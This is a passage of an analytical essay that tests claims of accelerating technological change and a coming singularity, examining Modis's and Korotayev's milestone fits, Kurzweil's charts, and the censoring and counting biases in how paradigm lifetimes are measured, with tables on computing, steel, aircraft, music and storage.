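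The list is more informative about the twentieth century without the curves. The gap after 1900 is 50 years and the gap after 1950 is 45. If gaps had halved every decade from 1900, the gap in 1950 would have been about a year and a half. Modis remarked that complexity grew at a high but fairly constant rate during the century, and that the sharp acceleration of the scientific age came earlier, around the time of the steam engine. But the gaps depend heavily on what counts as one event. A compiler who listed nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik separately would have gaps of a few years in the 1940s and 1950s, and would conclude that change had accelerated enormously.

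### The forecasts since 2002

The exponential curve predicted that the next milestone after the Internet would come in 2008 or 2009, with others in 2015 and 2018. The bell-shaped curve predicted a gap of 38 years. Modis first counted those years from 2000, which gave 2038, and later from 1995, which gave 2033.

In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2020) noted that the exponential curve had predicted three milestones by then and that "we have seen none". He took this as confirmation that the concept of a singularity is not needed. The bell-shaped curve puts a milestone around 2033, which he suggested could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

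This counts against the exponential, but Modis both made the forecast and judged the outcome. Someone else might have chosen the smartphone as a milestone for 2008. Modis recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

Then the milestone arrived early. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, studies the 14 most important milestones in human history since the domestication of fire, and counts AI as the latest, comparable in importance to the Internet. The dates are in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, where AI shares an entry with big data and social media at 2023. The last five milestones and their gaps are:

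| Milestone | Date | Years since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 287 |
| Modern physics | 1903 | 103 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 46 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | 28 |

The 2023 date fits neither of the earlier curves well, since it is about fifteen years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than the bell-shaped one. The shorter gap between milestones is a bigger problem for Modis than the ten-year error. In 2002 he expected milestones to arrive less often from then on, but the gap after the Internet is the shortest on his list.

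He now places the peak at milestone 13.71, between the Internet and AI. Interpolating between their dates gives about 2015. The earlier paper put the peak at about 1990, so in both papers it falls shortly before publication. He expects the next milestone around 2050, 27 years after AI, which is almost the same as the gap between the Internet and AI. The old fit put that milestone, the second after the Internet, in 2078.

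The new fit does not predict the date of AI, because it already uses that date. Modis describes it as a fit to the first thirteen milestones, but his method calculates the thirteenth milestone's complexity as the inverse of the time between it and the fourteenth, which is AI.

Modis has also split the single cluster he expected in 2020 around 2033 into two milestones, AI in 2023 and a cluster around 2050 that he thinks will probably include bioengineering and nanotechnology. If he had kept them together, the gap could have been 38 years or more, and the bell-shaped curve would have looked successful. The dates and order of older entries have changed as well. In the 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. In the 2026 list, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* follows 300,000 years ago. Modis calls the method a heuristic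 indicator, not a precise measure of complexity, which seems right.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a co-author of the population model in which technology and population feed each other, took the series that Kurzweil had borrowed from Modis and turned each gap upside down to get a rate. A gap of 50 years becomes 0.02 milestones a year. He then looked for the end date that gave the best fit, and obtained

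$$\text{milestones per year} = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. By this equation milestones came about once a millennium around AD 29 and once a century around 1829, and the rate becomes infinite in 2029. The fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation.

Korotayev compared this with a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently in Moscow. Panov's list has about twenty entries, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 as an end marker. It shares no sources with Modis's list, and 27 of its thirty references are Russian works or Russian translations. The two lists hardly correspond for long stretches of prehistory, yet Panov's gives almost the same equation, with a numerator of 1.886 and an end date of 2027.

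Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about both lists and many complaints about their dates, and began to take them seriously only when he saw this agreement. He does not expect anything to become infinite. World population followed a similar hyperbola only until the early 1970s, and he believes the pace of milestones has begun to slow in the same way. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) repeats the two end dates and maintains that the slowdown started some decades before them.

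The agreement is less impressive than it looks. A fit of 99.9% sounds like a law of nature, but on these axes nearly any list will fit well. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time between that event and the end of the list, and it is rarely a tiny fraction of it. Suppose someone scatters about twenty events completely at random along a logarithmic timeline covering the same span as Modis's gaps, about 8.5 factors of ten. Each gap is then a random fraction of the event's age. The logarithms (base 10) of such fractions have a standard deviation of 0.43, and the logarithms of the ages have one of about 2.45. The expected share of variation that a straight line accounts for is therefore about

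$$1 - \frac{0.43^2}{0.43^2 + 2.45^2} \approx 0.97.$$

Both lists are more evenly spaced than random scatter would be. Modis's list is evenly spaced partly because he gave each logarithmic bucket one milestone. Panov does not seem to have sorted his events this way. His even spacing may reflect a real regularity in history, or may arise because anyone covering four billion years in twenty entries will tend to spread them out evenly by order of magnitude.

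Korotayev has conceded part of this point. When he applied his method to events after the Big Bang, such as the formation of the first atoms and stars, he got a fit of 99.9996% and remarked that it "seems too good". If each event comes much later than the one before, the gap between them is practically the same as the later event's time since the Big Bang, so the rate is practically the inverse of that time whatever the data. He concluded that this was not a good test for a singularity. The same reasoning applies less strongly to the milestones on Earth, where the gaps are typically about half the age.

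The shared end date also has a simpler explanation. If each gap is about half as long as the one before, all the gaps still to come add up to roughly the length of the last one. The last gap on Modis's original list is 45 years and ends in 1995, so the hyperbola has to end within a few decades of 1995. Panov's last gap is 41 years and ends in 1991. Two such lists compiled around 2000 and brought up to date will give end dates in the early twenty-first century, even if their sources are very different.

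### Does the chart always point to now?

Soon after Kurzweil's book came out, Kevin Drum, a Washington Monthly blogger who accepted most of its argument, noticed that the countdown chart stops about thirty years before the book's publication. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kurzweil replied by email that one cannot validly extend a plot with two logarithmic axes. A logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future, because it counts back from the present and never reaches zero. To project a trend, one has to put time on a linear axis, as he had done in another chart of how quickly people adopted the telephone, television and mobile phones. The countdown chart only shows that change has accelerated in the past.

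The point about the axis is correct, but Drum filled in only the years from 1975 to 2005, which had already passed. If the line describes the past, it should fit those years too, and it plainly doesn't.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly went further, arguing that any such graph shows a singularity at time zero, which is always the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the singularity would have seemed imminent then, and people in the year 3006 will see the same thing. Exponential growth also looks almost vertical on ordinary axes wherever the plot stops.

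Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension of his chart "utterly invalid" and repeated the rule about linear time. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere along its length. He meant his singularity as something like the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see, and not as a point of infinite growth. For him, the important moment is when smooth growth reaches a level that transforms society. He gave the example of the Internet, where only a few thousand scientists cared about the early doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world.

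That answer works for the Internet, where one can count the nodes, but milestones per year have no such level to measure. Kurzweil's rule about linear time also counts against the chart. On the next page he printed a second version with the axes he recommends, linear time and logarithmic gaps. An exponential trend would appear as a straight line, but the curve stays almost flat for billions of years and drops nearly vertically at the end, so there is no straight trend to extrapolate. His forecast of ever-shorter paradigm shifts therefore rests on the adoption chart, which measures a different quantity.

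Kelly overstates the effect of logarithmic axes, which don't create a singularity by themselves. His objection is about how people choose events. If milestones had come exactly once a century for the last million years, the points would form a horizontal line at 100 years. If gaps had halved every decade down to one year today, the line would level off at one year. The line points to zero at the present only when gaps are proportional to how long ago the milestones occurred.

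Franklin's chart shows why this matters. Suppose he had Modis's list, cut off at the industrial revolution, and assumed that the remaining gaps add up to about the length of the last one. The last gap is 316 years and ends in 1777, so the end date would be 2093, far from 1800. Cutting the list off at 1900 gives 2023, and cutting it off at 1950 gives 2000. But the real Franklin would have used his own list, with more events from the eighteenth century and fewer distinctions among events that only matter in hindsight.

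### What fading memory does to a list

A list-maker who recalls one great event for each factor of ten would have events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them would be 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each a tenth of the one before and 90% of the age of the event that begins it. On Kurzweil's chart, the points would lie exactly on a straight line of slope one, with an end date at the present.

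This pattern doesn't require any acceleration. Great events could have occurred every ten years for the whole million years, and a list-maker who remembers only six of those 100,000 events could still produce it. An anonymous blogger gave the general argument in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006). If a compiler spreads events evenly along a timeline marked in powers of ten, each event's age is a constant multiple of the next one's, so the gap between them is proportional to the age. Compilers have reason to use such a timeline because they want to cover an enormous span and include something their readers remember. The blogger's example is that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events from the previous century as we list from the twentieth, whereas a modern compiler would list only the Reformation for that earlier century.

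The blogger also checked whether the gaps between milestones in Modis's data are proportional to the milestones' ages. On linear scales, a straight line accounts for 70% of the variation, but the oldest events largely determine that fit because their ages and gaps are so much larger than the rest.

The effect doesn't depend on neat powers of ten. Suppose that one notable event happens every year and that the chance of a compiler including it is two divided by its age in years. An event from a century ago then has a 2% chance of being listed, and one from a million years ago has a two-in-a-million chance. The expected gap between listed events is half their age, which is close to the gaps in Modis's list. For a steady pace of events to produce this pattern, the chance of inclusion has to fall in inverse proportion to age, at all ages from decades to billions of years. If it fell more slowly,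 a steady pace would give a line with a slope below one.

In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis raised the same doubt about his own work, asking whether the crowding of milestones might be only a matter of perception. People know more about recent events, and fewer distant ones stand out in collective memory, which he thought would be enough to explain the pattern. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) had found that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seemed to be shrinking and would reach zero within a few decades, and wondered whether this was a by-product of how people allot memory to the past. In the published version, Schmidhuber (2007) nonetheless extrapolated the series. He projected the next radical change by 2015, a quarter of a century after the World Wide Web of 1990, and convergence between 2030 and 2040.

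Some of the crowding of milestones toward the present must be real. Archaeologists find that makers of stone hand axes kept to much the same design for over a million years, and forgetting could not hide a Stone Age equivalent of the twentieth century. Population growth would produce some of the crowding even if each person were no more inventive. But the chart would look much the same if forgetting were the only cause, so we can't use its slope to measure how fast the gaps have been shrinking.

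### Lists on other scales and from other times

Some milestone lists were not compiled on a logarithmic timeline, including two of Modis's sources. Sagan's calendar compresses the 15 billion years from the Big Bang to the present into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His entries for the age of animals, from the first worms to the early primates, are roughly 40 million years apart. Those for recorded history are about 500 years apart, at 4,800, 4,300, 3,800 and 3,400 years ago, and so on to the Renaissance and the present. Within each period, the gaps stay roughly the same. A single final entry, "Widespread development of science and technology" and its consequences, covers the last 500 years.

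The table from the 1991 symposium has a similar run of evenly spaced dates. It lists animals without backbones at 600 million years ago, fish at 500 million, land plants and animals at 400 million, coal swamps at 300 million, dinosaurs and birds at 200 million and flowering plants at 100 million. Only the arrival of humans, two million years ago, does not fit the 100-million-year spacing.

Modis commented that Sagan seemed to be filling time buckets in his linear calendar instead of following the spacing of events. That is a reasonable criticism, but it applies equally to a compiler who works in powers of ten. Evenly spaced entries on a logarithmic calendar may also be an artefact of the scale.

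Merging lists adds another distortion because specialists record their own period in detail. Modis admitted that this gave his milestones uneven weights. One of his sources names fourteen human ancestors and relatives within the last 4.4 million years, while the astronomers Barrow and Silk use only 23 entries for the whole history of the universe. Pooling the two lists makes recent prehistory look more eventful because anthropologists described it in more detail.

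Lists from earlier centuries would provide a much better test of the two explanations. If Korotayev's equation describes history, milestones around 1800 came roughly 110 years apart, and a careful compiler at the time should have found gaps of about that length, with no sign of a singularity until the twenty-first century. If the pattern comes from memory, a list from 1800 should show gaps shrinking to a few years just before 1800, and one from 1900 should show the same just before 1900. The published sources that Modis names date from the last decades of the twentieth century, and Panov drew up his list a few years later, so neither can distinguish between the two explanations. Kelly's Franklin is only a thought experiment. Encyclopaedias and universal chronologies from those centuries exist, and measuring the gaps in them would take little more than the arithmetic Modis and Korotayev have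 already done. The main difficulty would be comparing standards, because a compiler in 1800 could not have known which events of the 1790s would still seem important in 2000.

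## Two errors that make recent paradigms look short-lived

Most milestones replaced nothing, so a better test is to date regimes directly and check whether later ones lasted less time. Recent regimes can look shorter-lived than they are in this test because people leave out regimes that have not ended and divide recent history more finely than the distant past.

### Regimes that have not ended

In March 2015 a graph of musicians' ages at death spread on social media. It seemed to show that blues and jazz musicians lived about as long as other people, while rap and hip-hop musicians died at about 30. Calling Bullshit's *Musicians and mortality*, a case study from a course on misleading data, explains the gap. Rap was less than 40 years old and its performers had mostly started young, so any who had already died must have died young. Most rappers were still alive, and the graph left them out.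 Dianna Kenny, the researcher behind the data, had pointed this out in her article and corrected for it in her scholarly work, but the graph spread without her warning.

When some paradigms have not yet ended, only their minimum lifetimes are known, a condition statisticians call right-censoring. Averaging only the finished lifetimes gives a figure that is too low. The error is largest for the most recent paradigms, so it can look like a trend toward shorter lifetimes.

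Suppose paradigms are not getting shorter-lived. Each one has the same chance of losing the lead in any year, however long it has led, and the average lifetime is always 30 years. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of still leading after $t$ years is $e^{-t/30}$. In 2026 a historian collects all the paradigms that have ended and averages their lifetimes by starting date.

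| Paradigms begun in | Share ended by 2026 | Average lifetime of those that ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 96% | 26.3 years |
| 1946 | 93% | 24.0 years |
| 1966 | 86% | 20.6 years |
| 1986 | 74% | 15.7 years |
| 2006 | 49% | 8.9 years |
| 2016 | 28% | 4.7 years |

The apparent average lifetime falls sharply, although the true average is 30 years in every row. Between the last two rows, it falls fast enough to halve in about eleven years, close to the pace Kurzweil claims.

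To get these averages, let $m$ be the true mean and $w$ the window, meaning the years between the start and the observation. Weight every lifetime shorter than $w$ by its probability, add them up, and divide by the probability that a lifetime is shorter than $w$:

$$E[T \mid T < w] = \frac{\int_0^w \frac{t}{m}\,e^{-t/m}\,dt}{1 - e^{-w/m}} = m - \frac{w\,e^{-w/m}}{1 - e^{-w/m}}$$

For a long window, the last term goes to zero and the average approaches $m$. For a short window, the average approaches $w/2$, because endings are spread almost evenly across the window. Recent paradigms then appear to have lasted about half the time since they began, whatever their true lifetime.

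The apparent collapse in lifetimes also depends on when they are measured. In 1976, a historian would have found that paradigms begun in 1956 and already finished had lasted an average of 8.9 years. By 2026, the average for finished paradigms from 1956 is 22.5 years. Researchers can therefore check an old claim that lifetimes are shrinking by looking up the same paradigms again.

The size of the error depends on how much lifetimes vary. If every paradigm lasted exactly 30 years, none of those begun in 2006 would have ended, and the historian would have no recent lifetimes to average. Exponential lifetimes vary a great deal. Nobody has shown that paradigm lifetimes are exponential, but any distribution that includes some short lifetimes would also make recent paradigms look shorter-lived than they are.

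### Counting the unfinished regimes

Both of the usual remedies treat the years an unfinished paradigm has lasted so far as a minimum for its lifespan. Here are eight invented paradigms, observed in 2026.

| Paradigm | Took the lead | Lost it | Years in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1930 | 1950 | 20 |
| B | 1940 | 1985 | 45 |
| C | 1950 | 1980 | 30 |
| D | 1960 | still leads | 66 so far |
| E | 1975 | 1985 | 10 |
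| F | 1985 | still leads | 41 so far |
| G | 1995 | 2010 | 15 |
| H | 2005 | still leads | 21 so far |

The five finished regimes lasted 24 years on average. Those that began before 1970 averaged 31.7 years and those that began later averaged 12.5, so lifetimes seem to have fallen by 60%.

The simpler remedy is to divide the number of endings by the total years that all the paradigms spent in the lead, including those that haven't ended. Five endings in 248 years is about 0.02 a year, which gives an average lifetime of 49.6 years. The early group had 3 endings in 161 years, for an average of 53.7 years, and the late group had 2 in 87 years, for an average of 43.5. The apparent fall of 60% shrinks to 19%, and one more or one fewer ending in either group would either reverse that fall or more than double it.

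This method assumes that a paradigm's chance of losing the lead is the same at every age. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to follow patients after treatment, does not need that assumption. To compute it, we go through the ages at which regimes ended, in order. At each age, we find what share of the regimes that reached it also survived it, and multiply that by the share that survived all the earlier ages.

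| Age | Regimes observed to this age | Endings | Estimated share still leading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 88% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 75% × 5/6 = 63% |
| 30 | 4 | 1 | 63% × 3/4 = 47% |
| 45 | 2 | 1 | 47% × 1/2 = 23% |

Only four regimes remain at age 30, because H has been observed for just 21 years. H counts fully until age 21, then leaves the sample without being counted as having ended. The estimated share of regimes still surviving falls below half at age 30, so the median lifetime is 30 years, compared with 20 for the finished regimes alone. The method can't estimate survival beyond 45 years, when D is the only regime left, so calculating an average lifetime requires a further assumption.

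Both remedies also assume that unfinished paradigms face the same risk of ending as others of the same age. Pooling a paradigm from 1930 with one from 2005 therefore assumes that start dates make no difference, which is what the test is meant to find out. A test for a trend has to apply the remedy to early and late starts separately or include the start date as a variable.

The error is large even with plenty of data. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) covers more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Among companies that both appeared and disappeared within that period, the half-life was about 7.0 years, and this estimate rose with a longer window, as the formula predicts. Including the companies still alive at the end gave a half-life of about 10.5 years from a curve fitted to the Kaplan-Meier estimate, and 11.9 years when calculated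 from the number of endings divided by total years lived. Companies are not paradigms, and nearly half of the disappearances were mergers or acquisitions. But Daepp and colleagues also found that a company's yearly risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age, so exponential lifetimes do occur in real data.

Their data had a second fault that also makes the past look more stable. Hardly any company in the database disappeared before 1975, and every company already listed in 1950 lasted at least 19 years, so the early records evidently favour survivors. This bias had little effect on their half-life estimates, because the database contains few companies from the early years. A history of technology has fewer cases than a company database, and its bias is probably worse, since a paradigm that led for three years in the 1890s is easily forgotten. Kaplan-Meier can't correct for paradigms missing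 from the list.

### One paradigm or twenty-three

The second error is counting paradigms at different levels of detail. A chip can count as one paradigm or as a long series of process generations, each a new manufacturing method that makes transistors smaller. The industry introduced 23 named generations from 1971 to 2025, going from 10 micrometres to 2 nanometres. People who work with a technology know its separate versions, which people later merge into one, much as compilers of event lists remember more of their own century. If a list counts the steam engine once and chips 23 times, lifetimes will seem to shrink sharply.

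A single series can be divided in several ways. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) took the densest Fairchild or Intel chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and measured its transistors per square millimetre. They fitted the series first as two phases of exponential growth, then as two S-curves, and finally as six smaller S-curves. The table compares their results with two other ways of counting.

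| What counts as one step | Length of successive steps | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Whole paradigms: separately wired transistors, then chips | about 10 years, then over 50 and unfinished | longer |
| Two exponential phases | 13 years, then about 40 and unfinished | longer |
| Two S-curves | 9.5 years each | none |
| Six S-curves, from midpoint to midpoint | 6, 8, 11, 8 and 9 years | slightly longer |
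| Named process generations | about 3 years each until 1999, about 2 since | shorter |
| Separately wired transistors as one step, chips by generation | about 10 years, then 3, then 2 | much shorter |

The first and last rows show opposite trends, although both describe the same machines. The mistake in the last row is obvious here, but it is easy to make when the entries come from different books.

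These lengths measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. The 9.5 years is the time density took to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling on each S-curve, not the length of a regime, and the midpoints of the two curves are almost thirty years apart. Since at least 1997, manufacturers have chosen the names of process generations for marketing, and the names no longer match any dimension on the chip. New names have come faster since 1999, but Burg and Ausubel find that actual miniaturisation has slowed markedly since about 2000.

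We can't use statistics to choose the level either. Six S-curves describe chip density better than two, and two do better than the exponential phases, by a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the waves to particular techniques, such as silicon gates for the third and deep-ultraviolet lithography for the sixth. *The real cost of sequencing* also describes Moore's law as many S-curves laid on top of one another. A good fit shows that progress came in bursts, but whether each burst was a new paradigm depends on how we define the word.

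If the basic approach is making transistors smaller on a chip, each process generation is an improvement within a single paradigm. Someone deciding when to replace a chip factory's equipment has good reason to count generations instead. Either level is legitimate if applied to the whole history. Counting generations of chips means also counting generations of vacuum tubes and relays, for which the records are thinner.

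### How little six regimes can show

Suppose a historian avoids both errors and dates a single lineage, a series of technologies that did the same job one after another. In this example, which is also invented, six regimes ran from 1900 to 2020 and lasted 35, 12, 30, 9, 20 and 14 years. The first three average 26 years and the last three 14, which looks like a clear decline.

To estimate the halving time, take the base-2 logarithm of each lifetime, plot it against the year the regime began, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the number of halvings per year. Here it is 0.011, so lifetimes halve about every 91 years. The scatter around the line gives the slope a standard error of 0.0083. With six points and two fitted numbers, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors either way:

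$$0.011 \pm 2.78 \times 0.0083 = 0.011 \pm 0.023 \text{ halvings per year}$$

The interval runs from 0.034 to −0.012, or from lifetimes halving every 29 years to lifetimes doubling every 84. A steady lifetime is well inside it. The calculation is approximate, since it assumes that the scatter is normally distributed and ignores that each regime starts when the last one ends, but six points would be too few to be informative even with a more careful method. If lifetimes varied as much as exponentially distributed ones do, the interval would be wider, from halving every 19 years to doubling every 32.

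Six regimes can rule out an extreme decline, but they can't distinguish a moderate decline from no decline. For example, a fixed halving time of ten years means 0.1 halvings a year, which is far outside both intervals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving time of 100 years, one would need about thirty regimes spread over the same period with the scatter in this example, or over 200 with exponentially distributed lifetimes.

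Splitting regimes into smaller pieces adds data points, but the resulting estimate, though more precise, is of how fast versions succeed each other rather than how long paradigms last. More regimes at the same level have to come from other fields, whose histories are not always independent. The transistor displaced the vacuum tube in radios, telephone amplifiers and computers within a few decades, so three lineages that include this shift contain less than three times the information of one.

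### What a sound test needs

A sound test uses one definition of a paradigm, at one level of detail, chosen before looking at the dates and applied as strictly to the oldest regimes as to the newest.

The dates also need a rule. The chip began around 1958 if counted from its invention, and several years later if counted from when most new computers used it. Dating old regimes from their invention and recent ones from their commercial success makes the old ones look longer-lived. A workable rule would start a regime when the paradigm first accounts for more than half of new sales in its field, and end it when its share drops below half. The rule also has to cover paradigms that lose the lead and regain it. Daepp and colleagues faced the same problem with companies that stopped reporting sales for some years and then resumed, and added the later years to the same lifetime instead of recording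 a new birth.

Unfinished regimes stay in the data with the length they have reached so far. The test also needs several lineages, and how they are chosen matters as much as how many there are. Recorded music is a popular example because its formats have changed so often. A sample of fields like that will show rapid turnover whatever happened elsewhere, so the sample should also include fields where the same approach has led for a century, which historians tend to overlook.

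## Successive technologies that did the same job

The most direct way to test whether paradigms are getting shorter-lived is to list the technologies that did one job in turn and see how long each one led. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil divides the history of computing into five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, machines built from relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum-tube computers, computers with separately wired transistors, and integrated circuits. He names a machine for each but doesn't say when each paradigm took or lost the lead.

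### The five computing paradigms

The table counts a paradigm as leading during the years when most new designs used it. A rule based on sales doesn't work for the 1940s, when engineers built only a handful of computers. The dates are rounded, and a historian could move most of them by a few years.

| Paradigm | Key component invented | Led from | Years in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | 1880s | 1890 | 50 |
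| Relays | 1835 | 1940 | 5 |
| Vacuum tubes | 1906 | 1945 | 14 |
| Separate transistors | 1947 | 1959 | 9 |
| Integrated circuits | 1958 | 1968 | 58 so far |

The four finished paradigms did not lead for steadily shorter periods. The first led for a long time, and the next three for short periods with no clear trend. Relays led for the shortest time. Their timing was unlucky, because governments at war paid for electronic computers within a few years of the first relay machines, and radio makers had already been using vacuum tubes for decades.

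The gaps between inventions shrink more regularly. The vacuum tube came 71 years after the relay, the transistor 41 years after the tube, and the chip 11 years after the transistor. The chip is now 68 years old and nothing has replaced it, though anyone extending that series in 1960 would have expected a replacement before 1970.

The delay between inventing a component and building most new computers from it also fell, from 105 years for relays to 39 for tubes, 12 for transistors and 10 for chips. Part of the fall happened because engineers became much better at turning a laboratory device into a product. But the early delays were also long because nobody was trying to build an electronic computer when the relay was invented in 1835 or the tube in 1906. By the time the transistor was invented in 1947, computer designers were eager for anything more reliable than a tube.

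In *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), the investor Steve Jurvetson describes the CMOS transistor, the low-power design in nearly all modern chips, as following an elongated S-curve of its own. CMOS became the standard for new chips during the 1980s and has led for about four decades, nearly three times as long as vacuum tubes. The chip's long regime is therefore not just a result of grouping several short ones under one name.

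### What happened to the 2019 deadline

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when he thought transistors would reach their atomic limit. He expected a sixth paradigm of three-dimensional circuits to take over. His candidates included carbon nanotubes, stacked silicon, and optical, DNA and quantum computing.

Chips did not reach the physical limit when predicted. The narrowest parts of the leading chips of 2019 were silicon fins about six nanometres (a few dozen atoms) across, and neighbouring transistors were more than fifty nanometres apart. Chip makers have since released generations with smaller features.

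Moore's law has weakened, and whether it has ended depends on whether the phrase means the original two-year doubling. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors on 217 square millimetres of silicon, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose about 500-fold, or nine doublings in 22 years, which is one every two and a half years. This comparison overstates the recent pace, because graphics chips pack transistors more tightly than ordinary processors do.

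Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, the integrated circuit, is still in place. The fastest computers of 2026 use integrated circuits on silicon, as the Cray-1 did when it was the fastest in 1976. Parts of his sixth paradigm have arrived, but as improvements to the fifth. Makers of flash memory began stacking storage cells in layers in 2013 and now stack hundreds of them. Makers of AI processors mount stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Calling stacking a new paradigm seems generous under Kurzweil's own definition of a paradigm shift, a fundamental change in approach, because each layer is still a pattern printed on silicon. If stacking does count, flash memory changed paradigm roughly on his schedule. Nanotubes, optics and DNA have not displaced silicon in any mainstream computer.

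### Steel, aircraft, phones, music and storage

One lineage is weak evidence, so the next table adds five more. For computing, steel, aircraft and music, each length is the number of years the technology led its field. For mobile networks and storage, it is the time between one launch and the next, because the older technology often stayed in use for years alongside the newer one. A plus sign marks a period that had not ended in 2026.

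| Field | Successive technologies | Lengths in years | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | The five above | 50, 5, 14, 9, 58+ | shorter, then much longer |
| Steelmaking, United States | Bessemer (about 1870), open hearth (1908), basic oxygen (1970), electric arc (about 2002) | 38, 62, 32, 24+ | longer, then shorter |
| Airliner engines | Piston (about 1920), jet (about 1960) | 40, 66+ | longer |
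| Recorded music, United States | Vinyl (about 1955), cassette (about 1983), CD (1991), download (2012), streaming (2015) | 28, 8, 21, 3, 11+ | shorter, unevenly |
| Mobile networks | First to fifth generation (1979, 1991, 2001, 2009, 2019) | 12, 10, 8, 10, 7+ | level |
| Computer storage | Punched cards (1890), magnetic tape (1951), hard disk (1956), optical disc (1982), flash drive (2000) | 61, 5, 26, 18, 26+ | no trend |

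Only music looks much like Kurzweil's claim, and even there the lengths go up and down.

In steel, whether paradigms are getting shorter-lived depends on the country. The Bessemer process blew air through molten iron. The open-hearth furnace replaced it because it worked slowly enough for steelmakers to control quality and could melt scrap. An open hearth took most of a working day to make a batch, while a basic oxygen furnace takes under an hour. Even so, the basic oxygen furnace became the main American method only 18 years after its first commercial use in Austria. The electric arc furnace then overtook it in the United States, which has plenty of scrap to melt. Worldwide, basic oxygen furnaces still make about 70% of steel and have led for roughly half a century.

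The record for aircraft is unusually good. In *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, Frenken and Leydesdorff (2000) compared 143 airliner designs on six characteristics, including engine power, wingspan, speed and range. They calculated the ratios between all six for each design and measured how much these ratios differed from one design to another. If two aircraft have nearly the same ratios, one is a scaled version of the other, and their engineers were working within the same approach.

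The piston-engined Douglas DC-3 of 1936 and the jet-powered Boeing 707 of the late 1950s each started a long run of scaled successors. From the DC-3 to the DC-7 of 1956, Douglas doubled the speed of its piston aircraft and raised their range and maximum take-off weight fivefold. Propellers then reached a physical barrier, because they lose efficiency quickly as an aircraft nears the speed of sound. Engineers expected this and developed jets before the old approach failed. Jets took the lead, but turbine-driven propellers are still used on short routes.

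Several details in the study are evidence against acceleration. Manufacturers introduced new models considerably faster before the Second World War than after it. Douglas later introduced a new model every 5.6 years on average, Boeing every 6.2 and Fokker every 8. The rest of the industry also took a long time to settle on the jet. According to Frenken and Leydesdorff, convergence across firms became rapid only after manufacturers had reworked the original designs, with aircraft such as the DC-4 for pistons and the Boeing 767 for jets. The 767 entered service in 1982, about 24 years after the 707, whereas the DC-4 followed the DC-3 by roughly a decade.

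New generations of mobile networks launch about every ten years because people plan them that way. Governments have to release radio spectrum, and an international process sets the requirements for each generation years in advance. The industry now aims to launch the sixth around 2030. But regular launches haven't led to regular periods of dominance. Worldwide, the second generation had more connections than any other until about 2018, when the fourth passed it, so the third never led. Treating the gaps between launches as lifetimes would wrongly give the third generation eight years in the lead.

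Storage shows how much the level of counting matters. Coccia (2019), in *Killer Technologies*, follows the 3.5-inch floppy disk from 1983 to its decline in the mid-1990s and names USB as the technology that destroyed it. He notes that Apple's iMac of 1998 was the first consumer computer to drop the older ports in favour of USB. The floppy's regime, on these dates, lasted little more than a decade. But a floppy is one form of magnetic disk, and magnetic disks have stored computer data since 1956. Flash memory has now replaced them in most laptops, while hard disks still hold most of the data in large data centres. (The floppy's fall also began before its supposed killer existed. USB is a type of connection, and the first USB flash drives went on sale in 2000.)

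### The music formats

Music is the example people most often give. Coccia (2020), in *Cyclical Phenomena in Technological Change*, used the American record industry's revenue figures from 1973 to 2019 to measure each format's cycle, from the year it first earned money to the year it practically stopped. He was mainly interested in the shape of the cycle, and found that formats took longer to rise than to fall, with the rise making up 61% of the cycle on average.

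| Format | Start | Peak | End | Years to peak | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl | 1930 | 1979 | 2019 | 49 | 89 |
| Cassette | 1964 | 1990 | 2005 | 26 | 41 |
| 8-track tape | 1965 | 1978 | 1982 | 13 | 17 |
| CD | 1983 | 2001 | 2019 | 18 | 36 |
| Download | 2004 | 2012 | unfinished | 8 | unfinished |

The whole cycles average 46 years with a standard deviation of 31, a wide spread for four cases. They suggest a decline only when vinyl is included, since the other three last 41, 17 and 36 years, with no clear direction. The time to peak falls more convincingly, from 49 years to 8, though a format can keep its lead after its peak. Coccia does not test either measure for a trend.

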